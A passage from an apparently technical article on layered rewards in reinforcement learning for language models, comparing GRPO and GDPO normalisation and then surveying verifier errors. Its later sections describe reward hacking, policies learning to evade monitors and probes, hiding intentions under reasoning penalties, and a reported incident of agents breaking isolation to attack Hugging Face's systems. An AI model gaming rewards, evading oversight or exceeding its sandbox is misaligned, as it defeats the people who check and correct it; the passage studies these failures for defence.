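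The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. According to Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO and the version of GRPO used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 do this. The all-rejected group then has advantages between −0.05 and 0.05, and a reward gap of 0.1 becomes an advantage gap of 0.1 in every group. But without the division, a lower layer can also disappear from training, as happened in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment.

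### Different totals, same advantages

With only two responses, the division removes everything except which response scored higher. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two pass-or-fail rewards, so each response totals 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of about −0.71 and +0.71, as do totals of 0 and 2, and totals of 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse, and argue that a response that earns both rewards should be reinforced more strongly than one that earns only one.

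In a layered reward, the collapse also removes information about which layer separated the two responses. If both are correct and one has a bonus of 0.1, training favours that response exactly as strongly as it would favour a correct answer over a wrong one. Larger groups keep more of this information, but the all-rejected groups above show that the problem remains.

In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) use three graded rewards, for accuracy, coverage and fluency, to train image-captioning models. They prove that if the other responses in a group stay fixed, the advantage GRPO assigns to a response depends only on the sum of its rewards. A caption that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for coverage therefore gets the same advantage as one with those two scores reversed.

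Using only the summed reward is a drawback if the designer cares about the balance between equally important goals, but for a layered reward it is closer to a benefit. If the weights meet the dominance condition, the sum already encodes the ranking, and an algorithm that uses only the sum preserves that ranking within each group.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them. For response *i* and reward *k*,

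$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\epsilon}$$

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward *k* within the group, and *w*_k is its weight. The second step rescales all the advantages in the training batch together. Some runs failed to converge without this rescaling.

With GDPO, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, because the better response scores higher on both rewards. Another of the paper's examples is wrong. Two of its three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no update. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights they are all zero. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so its normalised values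 cancel the first reward's.

#### The tool-calling test

In the tool-calling experiment, a model must choose the right software tool and fill in its parameters. The correctness reward compares the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference answer, and ranges from −3 to 3. The format reward is 1 if the response contains every required section in the right order, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per question, and ran each algorithm five times. The table gives average results on BFCL-v3, a public set of tool-calling tasks.

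| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, original | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters, original | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures at both sizes. Each algorithm was run five times, which gives better evidence than a single run, but the averages were published without a measure of spread. The cause is less clear, because some of the gain may come from a different balance between the rewards. In the plain sum, correctness can vary by six points and format by only one, while GDPO gives both the same spread. A GRPO run with correctness rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 would help show how much of the gain this explains.

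The accuracy of the run that didn't divide by the standard deviation was within a point of ordinary GRPO's, but the run never produced the correct format, which even the original model managed in about one response in twenty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Another possible reason is that the division had been amplifying the format reward. When all four responses tie on correctness, GRPO turns any difference in format into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, a format difference of 1 is small next to correctness differences of up to 6 elsewhere in the batch. If this explanation is right, the effect that gives a reward model too much influence in groups where every response is rejected also lets a policy learn a small format reward.

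*Two is better than one* (2026) isolates the order of operations more cleanly. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two signals, one combining a clustering term with a format term and the other measuring the model's certainty about its own response. One version normalises each signal before adding them, and the other combines them without normalising each first. Both versions use the same prompts, random seeds and other settings, and their final advantages have about the same spread. Accuracy stays at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaks early and drifts down without it. Neither signal is a verifier that should outrank the other, so the result supports separate normalisation for signals of equal standing rather than for a hierarchy.

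### How separate normalisation loses the scale

If a designer ranks rewards by their size, GDPO loses that ranking because it normalizes each reward separately. Suppose a group of two responses contains a correct one that misses a bonus of 0.1 and a wrong one that earns it. Their total rewards are 1 and 0.1, so GRPO favours the correct response. GDPO gives the correct response +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for the bonus, and gives the wrong response the reverse. With equal weights, they tie at zero, and they would still tie if the bonus were 0.001.

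Applying the weights after normalisation solves this. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the correct response gets 0.71 − 0.07 = +0.64 and the wrong one gets −0.64. Liu and colleagues define GDPO's weights this way, as do Ye and colleagues. Switching an existing layered reward from GRPO to GDPO therefore also means moving the weights to after the normalisation step.

How small must the lower weight be? Let the verdict have a weight of 1 and a graded lower-ranked score a weight of *w*, in a group of *G* responses with mixed verdicts. After normalisation, the verdict separates accepted from rejected responses least when half of them pass, and the gap is then 2√((*G* − 1)/*G*). The lower-ranked score can separate two responses by at most √(2(*G* − 1)), which happens when one has the highest score, the other has the lowest, and the rest lie halfway between. Every accepted response therefore keeps a higher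 advantage than every rejected one if

$$w<\sqrt{\frac{2}{G}}$$

The limit is 0.5 for a group of eight and about 0.35 for a group of sixteen. It is a dominance condition for normalised rewards, and unlike the earlier condition, it gets stricter as the group grows. It keeps correct responses ranked above failing ones, but a correct response can still have a negative advantage. In the earlier PAPO example, a correct response with unusually poor style had an advantage of −0.15, which was still far above that of the failing response in its group.

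A gate is safer here because if only accepted responses can earn the bonus, a rejected response always has the lowest possible value on both rewards, and no positive weights can put it above an accepted one. Bands also preserve the order as long as the algorithm treats the banded reward as a single number.

#### Published criticism of GDPO

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents to act as caregivers, objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five normalised rewards. If the five have equal weights, the other rewards can outweigh a safety failure. With pass-or-fail rewards and a group of ten, the size used in that paper, the only response to fail on safety gets −2.85 for it. If it is also the only one to earn two of the other rewards, it gets +2.85 for each, so its total is positive and training reinforces an unsafe response. The paper also objects that GDPO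 adds up the rewards from all the turns of a conversation before normalising them, so the policy cannot learn which turn helped.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that GDPO is still a hidden form of reward weighting because it adds the normalised rewards into one advantage, and that conflicting goals can still pull the same update in different directions. This applies to any method that produces a single advantage per response, including one that uses a correctly weighted layered reward.

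Others defend separate normalisation on different grounds. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, points out that two rewards that move in opposite directions can cancel when summed, leaving a tiny standard deviation that magnifies noise. For example, suppose a correct answer and a bonus are each worth 1. If two responses are correct without the bonus and two are wrong with it, all four totals are 1. If one response then gains 0.01 from a minor style term, its advantage is +1.5 and the others get −0.5. The dominance condition rules out this kind of complete cancellation, because the lower layers can never offset a difference in verdict.

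GDPO can also magnify small reward differences. The same paper uses the small constant ε to stabilise a reward that barely varies within a group. This works when every response has exactly the same reward, but reward-model scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 still become advantages from −1.16 to +1.16 unless ε is about as large as their spread. GRPO applied to a summed reward magnifies such differences mainly in groups with tied verdicts, while GDPO magnifies them in every group and relies on the reward's weight to keep them small.

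GDPO preserves the weights better when the verdicts in a group are tied. If every response in a group is rejected, a lower-ranked score with a weight of 0.1 keeps that weight, because no later step rescales the group on its own. The batch-wide step can partly undo this. With groups of eight, it raises the effective weight from 0.1 to about 0.15 if half of the groups in the batch have mixed verdicts, and to about 0.76 if 1% do. The lower layer therefore regains most of its influence over the update on very hard data, where few groups have mixed verdicts.

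### Weights shared by a whole prompt

Multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by a common factor *c* has no effect under GRPO, which is why HERO's prompt weight may have cancelled out:

$$\frac{c\,r_i-c\,\mu}{c\,\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The paper does not settle whether HERO's code avoids this by applying the weight after the division. Tao and colleagues report training with GRPO in the verl library, and none of the key settings they list turns off the division. The weight runs from 0.5 to 2.0 in the main text, but from 0.4 to 3.0 with a steeper transition in the appendix.

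In the ablation, the run with the prompt weight was 3.8 points more accurate on HardVerify-Math, which is nine or ten problems out of 250, and had a small gain on the easy-to-verify tests. If the weight cancelled, the two runs used the same training procedure and these gains are noise. If the code applied the weight after the division, the gains may be real, but the weight also adds to the reward model's influence. The weight is largest where the reward model's scores vary most, whether or not the verifier accepted any response. At the appendix's limits on the weight, the top response in the all-rejected group of four above could have an advantage of 1.16 × 3.0 = 3.5, while the top response in the mixed group could have 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The policy would then learn about nine times as strongly from a rejected answer to one prompt as from a correct answer to another.

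A designer who wants to favour some prompts should multiply the advantages, after the division, by a factor that doesn't depend on the lower layer's spread.

### Filtering out tied groups

DAPO's dynamic sampling step discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. With a pass-or-fail reward, these are exactly the prompts whose responses all receive the same reward, so an implementation can just check whether the rewards differ.

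That shortcut stops working once a lower layer adds small differences to the rewards. Eight wrong answers with slightly different lengths or reward-model scores no longer have identical rewards, so the group passes the filter. The division then gives it advantages as large as any other group's. On prompts that the policy solves 5% of the time, about two thirds of the groups would contain no correct answer, and the lower layer alone would determine what the policy learned from them.

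Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling in their mathematics runs, where many responses initially exceeded the length limit. If their filter compared total rewards, an ungated length bonus would have kept a group with no correct answers in the batch whenever only some of its responses were short enough to earn the bonus.

Filtering on the verifier's output instead restores the original behaviour and limits the lower layer to choosing among responses in mixed groups. However, at a pass rate of 5%, the system has to sample about three groups for every one it keeps. Filtering also discards the all-rejected groups, from which HERO may get much of its benefit. A designer could instead keep those groups but give them a small fixed weight after normalisation, so that they cannot dominate the batch.

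### What to log for each layer

The mean of each reward shows whether the policy is earning it, but not how much it contributes to the update. A more direct measure splits each advantage *A*ᵢ into the parts that come from each layer, *A*_{k,i}, after all weighting and rescaling. Layer *k*'s share of the update is then

$$S_k=\frac{\sum_i A_{k,i}\,A_i}{\sum_i A_i^2}$$

The shares add up to 1, and a layer with a negative share mostly opposes the final advantages. In the mixed group with rewards 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05, the verifier's share is 99% and the reward model's is 1%. In the all-rejected group, the reward model's share is 100%. If a batch contains equal numbers of both kinds of group, the reward model accounts for just over half of the squared advantages, even though it never changes a reward by more than 0.05.

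Two of the 2026 papers track related quantities. *SAW*, which adjusts reward weights during training, tracks each reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). It found that in GRPO training with equal weights, on the same tool-calling task that Liu and colleagues used, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. A layer that has levelled off usually has little spread left, so the layers below it contribute more of the update. The coefficient is unsuitable for rewards whose mean is near zero, such as those in HERO's rejected band. *Two is better than one* measures how much each signal affects the probabilities of individual tokens, which is closer to what the policy learns than a share of the advantage.

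| Layer | Quantities to log |
|---|---|
| Hard rule | The share of responses that break each rule, and the share of groups in which every response breaks it |
| Verifier | The shares of groups with all responses accepted, all rejected and mixed verdicts, before and after filtering |
| Reward model | The spread of its scores within groups, and its share of the update in mixed and tied groups separately |
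| Shaping terms | The average of each term among accepted and among rejected responses, and each term's share of the update |
| All layers together | How often a rejected response has a higher advantage than an accepted one in its group, and how often an accepted response has a negative advantage |

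## What happens when the verifier accepts what it should reject?

The dominance condition stops a reward model's score from placing a rejected response above an accepted one, even when the verifier was wrong to accept the latter and the reward model correctly scores it lower. A stricter order therefore gives more protection against the reward model's errors and less against the verifier's.

HERO's narrow bands limit how much the reward model can offset the verifier's mistake. In the mixed group of four from the previous section, the two accepted responses earned 1.05 and 0.95, which gave them advantages of +0.95 and +0.78. If the second response is wrong and the reward model correctly scored it lower, training still reinforces it about four fifths as strongly as the correct one.

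The verifier may accept a wrong answer, or a right answer that the policy reached by forbidden means, such as copying from a file it was not supposed to open. A more accurate answer check helps catch wrong answers, but it doesn't help with forbidden means because the answer is right.

### When wrong answers spread

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which the paper calls hacks. Training raises the total share of accepted responses, but the reward does not distinguish correct responses from hacks. Let *q* be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the gradients of the log-probability of producing a correct response, a hack and a rejected response. The paper proves that *q* grows exactly when

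$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\;>\;0$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with the share of hacks when the gradients are held fixed.

For a policy with only three possible responses, one of each kind, and one adjustable number per response, the condition's first term is −1 and its second is 2*q*. The hacked share therefore grows if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses and shrinks if they make up less. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so the threshold can be higher or lower than one half. If practice on the task also strengthens the hack enough to make the first term positive, the hacked share will grow even when hacks are rare.

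Correct responses can become more common for a while even as the share of hacks grows. If the three-response policy is correct 10% of the time, hacks 30% of the time and fails 60% of the time, training makes both the correct response and the hack more likely. If it is still correct 10% of the time but hacks 80% and fails 10%, training makes the correct response less likely. The paper's simulations show a similar pattern: correctness kept improving when hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. Early gains in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

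### Why the training logs cannot reveal the problem

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that if a verifier gives the same verdicts in a case where every accepted response is correct and a case where some are wrong, training produces the same logs in both. An alarm based only on the logs would therefore go off equally often in each case. The paper also proves that no method using only the logs can guarantee fewer hacks (wrong responses that the verifier accepts) without making correct responses less likely. An update that suppresses hacks in one case would suppress correct responses in a case where the hacks and correct responses are swapped.

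These are worst-case results. A developer can often spot a bad response by reading it, but reading adds information about correctness that the verifier did not provide. The reward model in a layered reward may also provide such information, although the ordering limits its effect on the reward. A developer could still use that information outside the reward, for example by reviewing accepted responses with unusually low reward-model scores.

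### Correcting the verifier with audits

The paper's remedy is to audit some accepted responses with an exact check. Simply pushing the policy away from the hacks that the audits find could also discourage correct responses that resemble them. The method, called projected audit correction, therefore removes the part of the push that would change how fast total acceptance grows:

$$u=-\lambda\left(\nabla p_H-\frac{g\cdot\nabla p_H}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

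Here *p*_H is the probability of the audited hacks, *g* is the gradient of the verifier's reward, and λ sets the strength of the correction, which the algorithm adds to the ordinary update. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so if the correction lowers the probability of hacks without changing the total probability of acceptance, it must raise the probability of correct responses by the same amount.

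The experiment uses the digit-replacement task from the first section, in which the verifier checks only the last of six pairs. Each prompt contains a hint with the right final pair and wrong digits before it, so a policy that copies the hint earns full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% of responses were correct, compared with 95.2% with audits of a random quarter.

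The researchers planted this hack and taught it to the model before reinforcement learning, and copying is much easier than replacing six digits. The collapse therefore shows that this failure can happen, but doesn't show how often it does. The audits were also free of errors. Once the verifier accepts nearly everything, auditing a quarter of accepted responses means checking nearly a quarter of all responses, which would be expensive if each check needed an expert.

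*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a less encouraging result from Egashira and colleagues, who replaced a flawed verifier with a trusted one at regular intervals. They had to use the trusted verifier on every second step to keep accuracy from collapsing, and the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the flawed one. Their study and the one on projected audit correction use different tasks and hacks, so comparing them does not show whether projected audit correction makes better use of each check.

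Limiting how the policy changes may not help either. In one simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, hacks became more common under gradient regularization, as they did under ordinary training. Ackermann and colleagues had warned that their method could fail when wrong answers score highly across a broad region.

### Training on deliberately flawed verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares verifier flaws by training a four-billion-parameter model on each one while an exact verifier also scores every response. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Ten features, including the tool, the target and the user's role, describe each situation. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

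The true reward measures whether the explanation cites the right features. It is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites), with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. The model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The table gives results after 150 steps, with two figures where the researchers ran the training twice.

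| Training verifier | Flaw | Its own score on training prompts | True reward on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary citations | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores unnecessary citations | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% per feature | Misreads what the explanation cites | 0.81 | 0.821 |
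| Random noise, 15% per feature | Misreads what the explanation cites | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | May misread citations | 1.00 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. An extra citation never lowers the score, so the policy learned to cite between seven and nine features on average, compared with about four under the exact verifier. In one example, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. If those three were among the eight, precision was 3/8, recall was 1 and F1 was 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier would have given full marks.

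A verifier's scores were a very poor indicator of how much its errors harmed training. The true reward fell with the sufficiency verifier, which gave near-perfect scores, and rose with the verifier that used outdated rules, which gave much lower scores. The outdated verifier's scores were often wrong, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the training algorithm learns from comparisons within a group.

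Random noise with a 15% error rate per feature did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier. With ten features, that rate means the verifier makes at least one error in about 80% of responses. The outcome-only verifier failed because nearly every response stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

The researchers also tested each verifier before training, on pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew. The sufficiency verifier preferred the worse explanation in 21% of pairs, and the outcome-only verifier did no better than chance. These results, combined with the direction of the errors and how often responses tied, predicted the kind of failure in each run. A developer could run the same test on the total of a layered reward to see whether the lower layers correct any of the verifier's mistakes.

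The size of the drop in true reward did not replicate. Training with the sufficiency verifier lowered true reward by 0.218 in the original runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs on a second implementation. All ten runs showed a drop, and in seven it was more than two standard errors above zero. In one model, better preparation before reinforcement learning increased the drop from 0.017 to 0.087. A more capable policy may therefore exploit a flaw in the verifier more than a weaker one does.

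### Why a cheap judge can still work

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, where a judge decided whether each response met a list of criteria. Twelve language models served as judges, and three frontier models scored the trained policies.

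A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well a policy trained with it would perform. Policies trained with the open model Gemma 4 26B as judge averaged 1.0 point below those trained with the best judge tested, and grading with it cost about 1% as much as grading with a frontier model. A rule of choosing the cheapest sufficiently accurate judge led to policies that averaged 2.7 points below the best. On one medical test, this rule's policy fell 6.2 points short and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

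These averages probably overstate how well the cheap judges work. The researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how policies trained with it performed, and they left out runs that did not finish. They also never trained a policy with a frontier judge, so a better judge than those they tested may be available. Language models also gave the final scores, so a policy that had learned to get high scores from judges in general could have looked better than it was.

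In the same study, when Qwen3 8B judged the responses of a policy trained from the same model, the policy ended below its starting level. The judge agreed with the frontier models at an F1 of about 0.76. Gemma 4 26B had the same agreement on the hard medical questions and produced one of the strongest policies. One pair of runs cannot establish the cause, but it shows that judges with equal agreement on fixed responses can produce opposite outcomes in training.

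### Random and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi explain many such differences by asking whether the policy can cause the error. A random error depends only on whether the response is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability ρ₊ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ₋. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds the average reward for a wrong one by

$$J=(1-\rho_-)-\rho_+$$

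If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, *J* is 0.7. The reward still favours correct answers, but more weakly, and the policy cannot make the errors more likely. If *J* is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if *J* is negative, training favours wrong answers.

Models can tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so the formula for *J* does not capture everything that matters.

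A policy can exploit a verifier's error only if it can learn to produce what triggers the error. Egashira and colleagues made the verifier in arithmetic tasks accept any response that contained a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how often the policy already used the trick, multiplied by how much more reward the trick earned than the average response. This product, *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − r̄), also governed the simplified policy in the second section.

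Some verifier errors follow a pattern that the policy cannot exploit. In one study, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems barely changed. Wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys did more harm. When the wrong keys were the model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

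The three main studies therefore do not contradict each other. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives the policy a hack that it can use from the start and on every prompt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares exploitable flaws with random ones and with flaws that mostly preserve the ranking. Plesner and colleagues use real judges with an unknown mixture of errors, most of which their policies apparently did not exploit.

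The distinction is less useful for predicting how a new training run will go, because a developer rarely knows in advance which of the verifier's errors the policy will find. Those errors can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Their evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

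Studies also disagree on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more damage. One study in the survey found false positives slightly more damaging at the same *J*, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites another that found false negatives more damaging on GSM8K. The main reason to treat false positives as the greater danger is that the model being trained can exploit some of them.

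### Verifier error and specification error

A verifier error is a wrong judgment about whether an output meets the verifier's criterion. A specification error is a criterion that does not capture the purpose of the task. Gupta and Joshi draw this distinction for rubrics, where a better judge can fix only verifier errors, but it also applies to programs. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author intended.

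Even the exact scoring in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* can have a specification error. In tests on real access rules, the model trained with the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly every feature. Its precision tied for the lowest of any version, yet it had the highest F1, at 0.779. The F1 was calculated correctly, but on these rules the formula gave high scores for citing features indiscriminately.

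In a layered reward, audits against the verifier's own criterion would find verifier errors but miss specification errors. To find specification errors, the auditor has to judge the response against the purpose of the task. The exact check in the digit experiment did this because it covered all six replacements.

### Right answers by forbidden means

A verifier that receives only the final answer has to give equal answers the same reward, however the policy reached them. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore get the same reward if both end with the right result. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression, because the reward maps different behaviours to the same score.

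In one benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the labels are correct. Trained models often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter check of the rule's structure kept the verifier's reward close to the true reward, which was possible because the shortcut was visible in the response.

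Other forbidden means leave no trace in the answer. Enforcing a rule against opening an answer file or changing a test requires evidence of what the policy did, such as a record of its actions, and a detector to interpret it. The designer may intend the rule to be absolute, but it applies only when the detector detects a breach, so the policy faces an expected penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

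Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a detected hack earns −*c*, and the detector catches a fraction *d* of hacks. Suppose also that an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and that the detector never accuses an honest response. Hacking earns more on average whenever

$$(1-d)-d\,c\;>\;s$$

If a detected hack earns zero and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, hacking has a higher expected reward than honest attempts unless the detector catches at least 65% of hacks. With a penalty of *c* = 1 for detected hacks, the detector needs to catch only 32.5%. But on a task that the policy cannot solve honestly, *s* is zero. Cancelling the reward then does not deter hacking at any detection rate below 100%, because only an undetected hack can earn anything. With *c* = 1, hacking still has the higher expected reward on such a task if the detector misses more than half of hacks.

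The detection rate *d* falls during training because hacks that the detector misses earn full reward and become more common. Adding detectors makes it harder for the policy to find a hack that they all miss, but the policy still trains on the combined score, including that score's mistakes.

### Penalties for detected hacks

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested such penalties on Qwen3-4B. The model trained on programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let it overwrite the tests. They ran each setting ten times. The two detectors were a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a much larger language model that judged the response.

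Most runs with either penalty still learned to hack. The researchers closed the loophole and tested the models. Those trained with the judge did slightly better than the original model, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

The researchers also simulated detectors by reversing a random 10% or 30% of the true labels. These did at least as well as the real detectors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. The policy could learn which hacks a real detector tended to miss, but random errors had no pattern to learn. With the 90% accurate simulation, Wong and colleagues estimate that hacking received an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

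More frequent or heavier penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also taught the policy to evade the detector more often. Adding easier problems to the training data reduced hacking with or without a detector. Based on the inequality above, one reason may be that easier problems raise *s*, the chance that an honest attempt succeeds.

A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs worked better. No hacking broke out when the researchers repeated those runs with the probe in place, and the probe also suppressed hacking in new runs. In the new runs, however, the model's activations still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's readings, so a detector can become less reliable even while the rate of hacking stays low. Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to medical advice and biography writing, where some of the improved designs kept hacking at the level seen before training.

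*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports more success with penalties. It tested them by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to hack from examples. A flat penalty for each detected hack brought hacking below 20% and let the true reward recover, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. But the training system had access to the true reward or to whether a response was a hack, which real detectors can only estimate. Together, the two studies suggest that a penalty can work well if the detector is hard to fool, and that finding such a detector is the main difficulty.

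Removing the hacks from the examples before reinforcement learning worked better still. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78. Even a small share of hacks can matter. According to Gupta and Joshi, hacks made up only 1.2% of the examples in this study, yet two of the six models trained on these examples began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

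Penalising a model's visible reasoning also risks teaching the model to hide its intentions while it continues to hack, as Wong and colleagues note from earlier research. They trained their models without written reasoning, so all their detectors used the response or the activations that produced it.

### Impossible tasks and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident illustrates what can happen when a capable agent has no honest way to succeed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

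Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve as intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, but they still tried to cheat, looking for ways to make a forbidden route appear legitimate. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

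The incident fits the case where *s* is zero, but it does not show which training rewards, if any, produced the behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, and it relied heavily on AI systems to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The role of the impossible tasks is clearer, and a designer can remove some of the pressure they create by checking that tasks are solvable. A designer could also let the agent report that a task is impossible and reward the report if a separate check confirms it. That check would have to be reliable, because the policy could learn to exploit the new reward.

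### Preventing the breach instead of detecting it

If the policy has no write access to the test files, it cannot edit them, so no detector is needed to catch attempts. This restriction is closer to a hard rule than any penalty is. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which securing the graders of tool-using agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. In another study, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 programming tasks with exploitable tests for a total of $3.60.

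Most of this evidence comes from evaluating finished models, so it does not show how well the repairs would work while a policy trains against them. Restrictions also block only the routes the designer anticipated. OpenAI meant to isolate its ExploitGym agents from one another, but they still found a way to communicate.

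## What takes the verifier's place when no program can check the answer?

Most requests for writing or advice have no reference answer that a program can compare with the response, so designers usually divide the scoring. Programs check the requirements they can measure, such as a word limit. A judge decides which criteria in the prompt's rubric the response meets. A reward model, or another call to the judge, then gives an overall score, which can cover qualities the rubric leaves out. The programs are still the hardest to exploit, but they often check the least important requirements, so putting them first helps less than it does in mathematics.

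### One prompt, three kinds of score

Suppose a user writes: "My father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has a headache. Can he take ibuprofen? Answer in under 100 words, without bullet points." A program can count the words and look for bullet points, but it cannot check whether the advice is safe. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, so the rubric gives the most weight to a warning about this risk.

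Response A gives the warning in curt medical jargon. Response B is friendly and clear, but tells the user that ibuprofen is fine.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the risk of bleeding | 4 | met | not met |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | met | met |
| Names another painkiller to ask about | 2 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | not met | met |
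| Has a sympathetic tone | 1 | not met | met |

Both responses pass the program's checks. On the rubric, A earns 7 of 12 points (0.58) and B earns 8 (0.67). The overall score depends on whether the scorer notices the dangerous advice. A careful scorer might give A 0.6 and B 0.1, while one that judges mainly by tone might give B 0.8.

### Averages, all-or-nothing rewards and vetoes

The rubric score above is a weighted average, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as the standard choice:

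$$R=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

*s*ᵢ is 1 if the judge finds criterion *i* in the response and 0 if not, and *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for behaviour to avoid. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. B makes up for the missing warning by meeting four easier criteria, so in a GRPO group of these two responses, training would reinforce the dangerous answer and discourage the safe one.

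The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. In a weighted average, however, omitting even an essential criterion lowers the score by only that criterion's share of the weight. To meet the dominance condition, the warning would need a weight above 8, the total of the other four criteria.

The table compares this with other ways of combining the same verdicts.

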